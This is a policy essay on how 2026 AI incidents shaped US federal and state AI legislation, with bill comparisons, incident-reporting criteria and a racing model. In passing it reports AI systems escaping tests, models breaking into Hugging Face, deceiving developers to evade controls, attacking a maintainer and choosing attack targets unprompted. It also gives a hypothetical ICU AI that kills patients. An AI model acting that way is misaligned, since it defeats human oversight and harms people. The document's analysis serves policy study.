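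The most promising talks involved senators who could schedule a vote. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were building on a bill they had got through committee in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, was working on it too. On 10 September *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. By 15 September Thune was unsure whether his bill would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

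Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and January. Trump's signing of an accord with six AI companies can't have caused the stall, because it happened on 29 September, hours after that report appeared. But the prospect of a deal may have contributed. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said two weeks earlier that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, which gave hesitant senators a reason to wait.

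Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted a vote on a different bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and assess dangers such as loss of control. In a letter to congressional leaders, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that rogue AI agents hacking into websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. The incidents gave them a new argument for a bill they had already introduced a year earlier, in September 2025.

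John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate to pass an AI bill by unanimous consent, the quickest route but one that a single objection can block. The bill would have required AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by the companies themselves. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that anything more ambitious "would be impossible" before the midterms, but even his bill did not become law.

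In the House, Johnson called the warnings overstated. He said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China. He signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after Election Day. Trump called the danger a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. The export controls he had let the Commerce Department impose on Anthropic in June are some evidence of that power.

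On 16 September the House passed a bill on another AI-related subject, telling state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast. Electoral pressure may well have been influencing Congress that month, but over electricity prices, because voters see their power bills every month and few will ever see a model escape from a test.

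### Where the process broke down

An incident leads to a rule only if people pay attention, assign blame, mobilise, have a proposal ready and get it adopted. By September people were largely paying attention, though the senators who mattered most were doing so less. Several of these senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, when alarm was at its height.

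Blame for the summer's incidents was in dispute. A letter to the Senate's leaders, published on 16 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), held the companies responsible for the incidents and for not being fully open about them. Johnson and Trump answered a different claim, that AI might wipe out humanity. The employees' warnings may therefore have made opposition easier, because a politician could dismiss a prediction of extinction as exaggerated, while nobody could plausibly deny that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

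Groups did mobilise, and the ARI letter's signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group. They asked the government to set standards, require independent audits and leave state laws in place.

The last request concerned preemption, the main obstacle to an agreed text. Preemption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Many Republicans and AI companies want it so that developers face one set of rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed it unless the federal standard was strong. Disagreement over preemption had also held up oil spill legislation for about a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and it later stalled the privacy bill that followed the Equifax breach.

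The process therefore failed at adoption, for a different reason in each chamber. In the House, the Speaker would not hold a vote on a bipartisan bill. In the Senate, the majority leader was willing to consider a bill, but there was no agreed version. Roll Call found that no bill had enough support, so a vote might have failed anyway, and Trump might have vetoed a bill that passed.

In 2002, fear of the midterms helped push the Sarbanes-Oxley Act through Congress in weeks. Investors had lost money that summer and could name the culprits. The approaching election did not have the same effect in 2026. Most voters had suffered no direct harm from a rogue AI model, so members could go home to campaign without having voted on AI.

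### What the companies asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both lobbied for federal rules, which is unusual for companies facing regulation. Trump found this suspicious and asked, in a post linked by Solender, when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

The rules they proposed would probably not have done so. OpenAI's June blueprint called for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that these requirements depended on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. Congress could therefore pass requirements that nobody knew how to carry out.

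Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Next Web reported that officials would have to prove this to a court. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. The company said the bill reflected proposals it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June.

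Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. The need to go to court matters more here than the draft's thresholds for harm, which are the same as those in the July text of the FRONTIER Act (50 people and $1 billion). In June the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline in a day with a letter. Whether the draft would weaken that power depends on whether it would replace export controls or add to them.

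Neither company seems to have caused the September stall, since the leaders who refused to act rejected regulation that the companies said they wanted. The companies' lobbying probably had more influence on the content of the bills. Hashim worried that a weak law written by a company could satisfy Congress and close the policy window for years.

### What the election changed

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, but there is little evidence that they won because of AI. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War, so AI isn't needed to explain the Republican loss. Political groups funded by AI companies and investors spent heavily, but they supported candidates on both sides of the regulation debate, and their spending doesn't show that voters cared about AI. The best test would be to compare similar districts where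 candidates did and did not campaign on AI, or to ask voters what decided their vote.

Public concern about AI is better documented than the effect of that concern on votes. A poll for Transformer, a news publication about AI policy, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. A voter can hold that view and still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration.

The election most clearly affects the step that failed, because Johnson will lose control of the House schedule. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, has cited work on the FRONTIER Act as an example of what his party is doing on AI. Cantwell, who wants strong federal standards and independent testing, may replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Before the election, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately suggested to his party's leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if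 they won the House.

Democrats also have less reason to settle before January. After the 2002 midterms, Senate Democrats accepted Republican terms for the homeland security department partly because they were about to lose power. In late 2026 the incentives are reversed, so Republicans who want preemption would do better to bargain during the lame-duck session and Democrats would do better to wait.

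Two obstacles will remain after January. Democrats are far short of the sixty Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, and Trump stays in office until January 2029, with a veto that only two-thirds of each chamber can override. Democrats could try to avoid a veto by attaching AI provisions to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, but he could still demand weaker provisions before signing it.

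### Three bills in December

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, began as a bipartisan draft in June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it.

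*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, which contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
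| Safety standards | Set by the government | Approval depends on a licensing process | No binding federal standards |
| Power over release | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | No release without approval | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Automated AI research | CAISI can limit its pace and require human oversight | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
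| Republican sponsors | One | None | None, though Trahan is still talking to Obernolte |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to a reactor licence, because it would require a company to get permission before releasing a model. It would give the Trump administration's existing informal review a legal basis. It would also spell out developers' legal duty, so they would no longer have to guess whether ignoring the government might lead to export controls.

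The SAFE AI Act goes further. It would have government evaluators test a model before its developer used it internally, as well as before release. This would address a gap exposed by the Hugging Face break-in, which involved models that OpenAI was still testing. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others. The bill's outline, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

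Its most unusual provision concerns AI systems that do AI research. If models design and train their successors with little human help, capabilities might grow faster than anyone can test them. The draft would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and require them to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce because regulators would first need an agreed way to measure it.

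The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to examine in detail because its July text is public. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts developers into three tiers:

- Any developer that has trained such a model, or begun to.
- "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year.
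- "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Licensed verification organisations would also assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level.

"Acceptable" here means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a model is useful enough to justify considerable danger, and the licensed organisation would have to judge that argument.

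The July bill set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activity in an emergency, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). It also treated loss of control of a model as a reportable "critical safety incident", even if nobody was hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

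The treatment of state law has changed most. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill narrowed the override to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. ARI complained that this override would start immediately and never expire, while the new market for private verification would take years to develop. By December, all three bills let stronger state laws stand.

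Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, but the drafters of these bills have shifted more than Congress as a whole. In July 2025, well before the incidents, the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. A bill without preemption may also lose the support of Republicans and companies that mainly wanted preemption.

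### An emergency law that starts in eighteen months

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect eighteen months after it became law. That delay is more than twice as long as the series of shocks in 2026, which took eight months from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to the December deadlines for auditors. If Trump signed the act on 1 July 2027, its main duties would begin on 1 January 2029, nineteen days before his term ends. A new president would then decide how strictly to enforce them.

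A delay makes sense because the Commerce Department would have to hire evaluators who could earn far more at an AI company, and they would need tests that do not yet exist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about seventeen months after Three Mile Island to issue its emergency planning rule, even though it already had a staff and a licensing system. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set shorter deadlines, giving the department 180 days to write its rules and large developers a year to publish their frameworks. Regulators often miss such deadlines, as they did after the Dodd-Frank Act.

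The SAFE AI Act's emergency stop would be available almost immediately, which partly covers the gap. But until the evaluators were in place, the Commerce Secretary would depend on companies, whistleblowers and outside researchers to learn that a model was dangerous. The new power would mainly give actions like the June export controls a firmer legal basis, and would help little if the Secretary did not believe the danger was real.

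A delay also gives companies time to press for weaker standards. Congress could reduce that risk by starting a few simple duties immediately, such as reporting serious incidents and keeping logs, and leaving the tests until later. Companies already investigate their own incidents, so they would not need eighteen months to prepare to report them.

### Binding law in the states

State legislatures passed the binding rules that Congress did not, mostly without a disaster to prompt them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The law came out of ordinary bargaining. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Legislators used their report in writing SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025,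 before any of the 2026 incidents.

New York's RAISE Act also came before them. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers.

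Illinois is a less certain case because its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But according to Roll Call, Illinois's measure was already among the state frontier laws that the federal draft was meant to replace by 4 June, so the July break-in can't explain the bill's text. The Mythos announcement in April might have won the bill some votes, but California and New York had already given Illinois a model to copy.

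California adopted two more measures in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. The summer's incidents may have helped both pass, but the legislature had been working on them since early 2025. Both measures focus on the people who check AI systems, so they limit developers less directly than SB 53 does.

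None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. They mostly require disclosure, reporting and audits, which are easier to pass than a licensing requirement. These requirements are still binding, and neither an accident nor a change of party produced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Any comparison between incidents and elections has to include a third route, in which legislators pass a moderate law after a year or two of negotiation.

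State laws have also influenced Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the June draft borrowed the structure of the California and New York laws but left out incidents, covered by those laws, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The July bill included them.

### Did the shocks fail, or did they produce the bills?

On one reading, 2026 is a clear case of incidents failing to produce federal law. Congress passed none despite a series of shocks within months of each other, wide press coverage and several draft bills. Members had even less excuse than after many disasters, because the largest companies were asking for rules.

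The alternative is that the incidents influenced legislation slowly. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff wrote that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. He introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later. Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that break out of tests and hack other companies. If Congress passes one of these bills in 2027, much of its text will have come from the response to these incidents, although the election will have provided the votes to pass it.

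The second reading fits the SAFE AI Act best, because the Act's rules on internal testing and liability match what went wrong that summer. Its limits on automated research were probably prompted more by a warning, the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presented a separate bill, to monitor self-improving AI systems, as a direct response to the statement.

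That explanation fits the FRONTIER Act less well, because the first draft came out on 4 June, seven weeks before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. The July text is dated 22 July, one day after the admission. A supporter quoted by Rep. Trahan's office said the bill "wasn't a panic bill scribbled over a weekend". The export controls on Anthropic may have had more influence, since they came between the two versions. A week after that episode, LawAI, a legal research group, argued that it showed the need for a proper federal framework, and asked for stronger federal powers and narrower preemption. The July bill moved toward both, although other critics had asked for similar changes.

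The incidents therefore seem to have strengthened existing proposals and led to new ones, but not to have created the demand for a federal law. They have not yet won over many Republicans. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in July, while the SAFE AI Act has one and the MONITOR Act has none. Some of that decline reflects the election, because Democrats are about to take over the House and will need fewer Republican votes to pass a bill there. A bill still needs sixty votes in the Senate, and the stronger bills, with fewer Republican supporters, may be further from that number than the weaker FRONTIER Act was in July.

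Some Republicans are still interested in AI legislation. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who sponsored a kill-switch bill with Lieu, has argued that his party must address voters' worries about AI to win in 2028. If enough Republican senators come to agree as that election approaches, they could supply the votes that AI legislation still lacked after the 2026 midterms.

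## What kind of AI incident would be most likely to lead to binding limits?

The incident most likely to lead to binding limits on frontier developers is probably one in which an AI agent escapes its developer's control and visibly hurts people in the United States. It was clear which developer was responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and by December Congress had bills that addressed the problem, but there were no reported injuries. Terrorists or criminals using AI could do far more damage, but politicians could then blame them instead of the developer.

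### The warning-shot debate

People who worry about AI have long argued over whether a smaller disaster, or "warning shot," would make governments act in time to prevent a larger one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would get world leaders to act.

The online essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts that if a large technology company's AI killed many people, the response would be similar to the one after September 11, with new agencies, bigger intelligence budgets and heavy burdens on anyone building similar systems. Its argument is that the public would have someone to blame, as it did after Three Mile Island, whereas nobody could be sure who was to blame for COVID-19. The essay exaggerates Three Mile Island's effect on nuclear construction,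 but regulators did impose new duties on reactor owners after the accident.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic, arguing that governments had received a terrible warning about biological risks and still did too little to prevent something worse. In the discussion of the essay, a reader objected that COVID is only one example and suggested the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as a possible success. Another reply was that Soares seemed to have expected governments to act rationally and to have given up on them when they did not.

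AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists past events that activists used to argue for new rules, and rates each for harm and relevance to the problem. Scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to phase out CFCs two years later. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet it contributed to a European backlash that ended in a near-moratorium on them. The list is too selective to give a success rate, but it shows that an incident can turn the public against a technology that didn't cause it.

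Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks hoping for a warning shot is callous and mistaken. In one of Elmore's examples, an AI system that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients after deciding that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

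Others reply that if political change comes in bursts, campaigners should prepare for them by drafting proposals, protecting their credibility and getting to know officials. Elmore accepts this advice but says somebody still has to do the slow work of persuading people first. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* told readers that politicians might be unusually open to change and offered a template for writing to their representatives.

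The history of oil spills and homeland security suggests that having a proposal ready helps. It is less clear that the public needs to understand the danger beforehand. Voters did not need to understand auditing to be angry about WorldCom in 2002. But accounting fraud is easier to recognise than an AI system pursuing the wrong goal, so Elmore's worry about confusion is reasonable.

### How the main kinds of incident compare

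Past disasters suggest that a law is more likely when people can see the victims, agree on the cause, know whom to blame and have a remedy ready. The ratings below are rough judgements. "Ready remedy" refers only to remedies that would limit frontier developers, because an incident can easily lead to rules that apply to others instead.

| Incident | Visible victims | Agreed cause | Responsible party | Ready remedy |
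|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Medium; strong if services fail | Medium | Weak | Strong |
| Biological attack | Strong | Weak without records of AI use | Medium | Medium |
| Agent outside its developer's control | Weak so far; strong if people are hurt | Strong if logs survive | Strong | Strong |
| Harm to children | Strong | Medium | Strong | Weak |
| Job losses | Medium | Weak | Weak | Weak |

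**Cyberattacks** used to require money, time and expertise, but AI is changing this, according to Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute, who spoke on a conference panel described in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026). If an attack cut off water or emptied bank accounts, the victims would be obvious. But people would blame the attacker, who is often abroad, and some would also blame the organisation that left its systems open. The remedy for cyberattacks is further along than for any other type of incident, because the government already tests models for hacking ability and has used export controls against a developer. A law written after a cyberattack might therefore cover little besides hacking.

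A **biological attack** could kill the most people, but investigators would have to show that AI had made a difference. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that the accused had used AI, and he already knew some toxicology. If an attacker had used a commercial chatbot, the company's records might settle the question, but there would be no such records if the attacker had run an open model on a private computer. Congress could also respond by regulating the companies that make DNA to order rather than AI developers.

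When an **agent acts outside its developer's control**, there is no human attacker to share the blame. The developer trained the system and, if the agent escapes from a test, was running the test too. A remedy is also in draft, since the SAFE AI Act would cover testing inside the company. Elmore's hospital story is an example of this type. Such an incident would lose much of its advantage as a trigger for limits if the AI's role took months to establish, or if the developer, the hospital and the maker of the machines blamed one another.

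**Harm to children** gets a strong political response. Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at Oxford, told the panel that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and that more incidents would lead to more regulation. In the 1970s, Americans learned that researchers at Willowbrook, a New York institution, had deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis. AI Impacts lists that scandal, along with the Tuskegee syphilis study, as a cause of the National Research Act of 1974, which led to review boards for research on people. It is harder to prove that a chatbot harmed a particular child. Strait noted that action on social media had to wait for whistleblowers and internal studies, and conversations with chatbots are even more private. Any rules would probably concern age checks or chatbot design. Limits on frontier models would be an odd response, since a small,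 cheap model can harm a child as easily as a frontier model.

**Job losses** would hurt many people, but employers decide to cut jobs, and economists would argue about how much of the damage AI caused. The obvious responses, such as retraining and unemployment benefits, do not restrain developers. Job losses also usually build up over months, so they may matter more through elections than as a focusing event.

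### Minab and the PHP flaws

The deadliest event of 2026 linked to AI was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. In theory, it should have led to a strong response. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

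Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

Minab therefore had many victims but no agreed cause, and at least three organisations could be held responsible. None of the main federal measures on frontier AI that year was a response to it. This fits the ratings but is weak evidence for them, because the victims were foreign and governments rarely investigate themselves quickly during a war. Even a finding that Claude had chosen the target might have led only to new military procedures.

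The PHP flaws had the opposite combination, a clear technical cause and almost no victims. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, SC Media UK found.

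Here a software update fixed the problem, apparently in time. AI developers would also have been hard to blame, because people had written the faulty code and AI had helped find the flaws. If criminals had used the same flaws to shut down hospitals, the alarm might have led to demands to restrict models that can find them.

An earlier attack in Mexico did much more damage and drew much less attention in Washington. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, recounts how an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole hundreds of millions of records. Claude also identified a city water utility's control systems as a target without being asked, and planned a way in.

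The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, quickly alarmed American officials. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called OpenAI's chief executive in for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. According to the essay, the reactions probably differed because of how the incidents were presented. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly stressed how serious their own incidents were, while small security firms reported the Mexican attack. That is plausible, but the Hugging Face case also had an American victim and no criminal to blame, so it is hard to say how much presentation mattered.

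### Incidents that nobody counts

An incident can't focus attention if nobody recognises it as one. Gomez and colleagues tested how well formal rules pick out serious AI incidents. They drew up eight criteria and applied them in order to ten cases:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing exemption, such as one for military use, apply?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate immediately, even if nobody has been harmed.
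4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should treat them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Did it do permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?

Five of the ten cases qualified for escalation, which meant that countries should coordinate a response. They included a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that used Claude and a Russian effort to plant propaganda in chatbots' training data. Two more led only to an alert, including one in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The criteria excluded the other three: the ricin plot, the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets, and a case in which OpenAI allegedly did not tell the police about a user who later carried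 out a school shooting. An exemption for military use would also exclude Minab at the second step, regardless of how many children died. The PHP flaws might be excluded at the first step because AI did not cause them.

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why current laws miss incidents:

- **They often wait for proof of harm.** Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer might know about the theft but never learn what the thief did next.
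- **They look at incidents one at a time.** At its peak, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each might seem a moderate harm, but together they were a severe one.
- **Their thresholds are hard to apply or very high.** A developer cannot easily measure an "infringement" of fundamental rights, as the EU's AI Act requires. SB 53 has precise thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but these leave out serious harm on a smaller scale.
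- **They expect a single event.** OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This has no starting date and no end, so it never becomes an incident.

For the last problem, the study suggests copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and raise an alarm when losses exceed it. A sudden rise in users showing signs of psychosis would then count as an event. This method might also draw attention to harm to children, since a rising number can make news when a steady one does not.

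Ten cases are too few to show how often laws miss incidents, and some results depended on judgement. For example, the deepfakes and the psychological harm both qualified for escalation as severe, though neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm. The study's strongest point is that developers usually see a dangerous event first and have the least reason to report it. Other people may see the harm without knowing that AI was involved.

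Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 incident, was the first to disclose it, and said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had gone to law enforcement. Outsiders still needed OpenAI's permission to investigate. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days examining the incident after OpenAI voluntarily gave them access, and then published a 91-page report, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. By contrast, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, according to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They warn that if governments refuse to act without strong evidence, a company can delay regulation by keeping the evidence to itself.

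A legal duty to report would make this harder. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It cites research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Carmakers likewise exploited vague rules by denying that faults were defects or affected safety.

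Voluntary reporting has a more mixed record. An aviation scheme run by NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish people. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join as readily as airlines, partly because AI companies compete so fiercely. They also find that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, since people report fewer mistakes when they fear a fine. A sensible law might require prompt reports of serious incidents and protect people who report near misses. Congress would then hear about more potential focusing events, including some that companies would rather settle quietly.

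### Strong responses that restrain nobody

Governments can react forcefully to an AI disaster and still leave development unrestrained. For example, developers who expect punishment may publish less, move abroad or present their work as something else. One reader commenting on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* feared that a warning shot would stop the most advanced public projects, and that others would continue later in secret or in other countries. Large computing clusters are hard to hide, so small projects are more likely to continue in secret than the training of frontier models.

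The military might also take over AI development. Another reader pointed out that regulating civilian reactors did little to restrain nuclear weapons, and imagined a future where ordinary people could not buy advanced chips while AI laboratories carried on. After a foreign attack in particular, Congress might give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies more money for AI, much as it gave investigators new powers after September 11.

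An incident might instead lead the United States to speed up AI development. AI Impacts describes a "Sputnik moment" as an event that makes a country change direction, especially when it realises that a rival has a technology it lacks. If China used AI to damage the American power grid, Americans would see what a rival could do with it. Members of Congress could easily conclude that the United States needed better AI as soon as possible.

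Companies have milder ways to respond. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia launched an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI says in its safety policy that it will halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether the model in the break-in qualified. It did deactivate that model, a research prototype, but this is a much smaller step than halting development.

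### Would fear of a disaster slow a race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper first released in December 2025, argues that a warning shot alone would not slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The model has two players, such as the United States and China. AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability π. If it is not, each player suffers a loss of *D*, whoever deployed it. The player who comes second gets a share *S* of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

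- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever *V* is greater than *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is. But deployment is worth its own risks only if *V* is greater than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as *D* grows. (Tan's formal proof of this has a sign the wrong way round, but the conclusion is correct.)

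Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), AGI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 1 and the prize is worth 10. The table gives each player's expected payoff for two sizes of disaster.

| What happens | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| You deploy first | −13 | −33 |
| Your rival deploys first | −20 | −40 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the disaster makes both kinds of deployment worse, but going first is still exactly 7 better than coming second. Tan's comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if you wait, so it leaves out the last row. If the rival would also wait, both players do best by holding back.

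A real government would be unsure what its rival would do. With a disaster of 100, going first is the better choice only if the rival is more than 65% likely to deploy (13 / 20). With a disaster of 200, that threshold rises to 82.5% (33 / 40). So when there is any doubt about the rival, fear of a larger disaster does encourage restraint. In a RAND study that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation can be stable when the danger is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, and that this race is already under way.

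China would not necessarily race regardless. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters. Zhang and colleagues still recommended that regulators require companies to test for catastrophic risks, so official concern had not yet become a full set of rules. But that concern suggests a serious accident could worry both governments. The United States has not always put the race first either, as its export controls on Anthropic showed.

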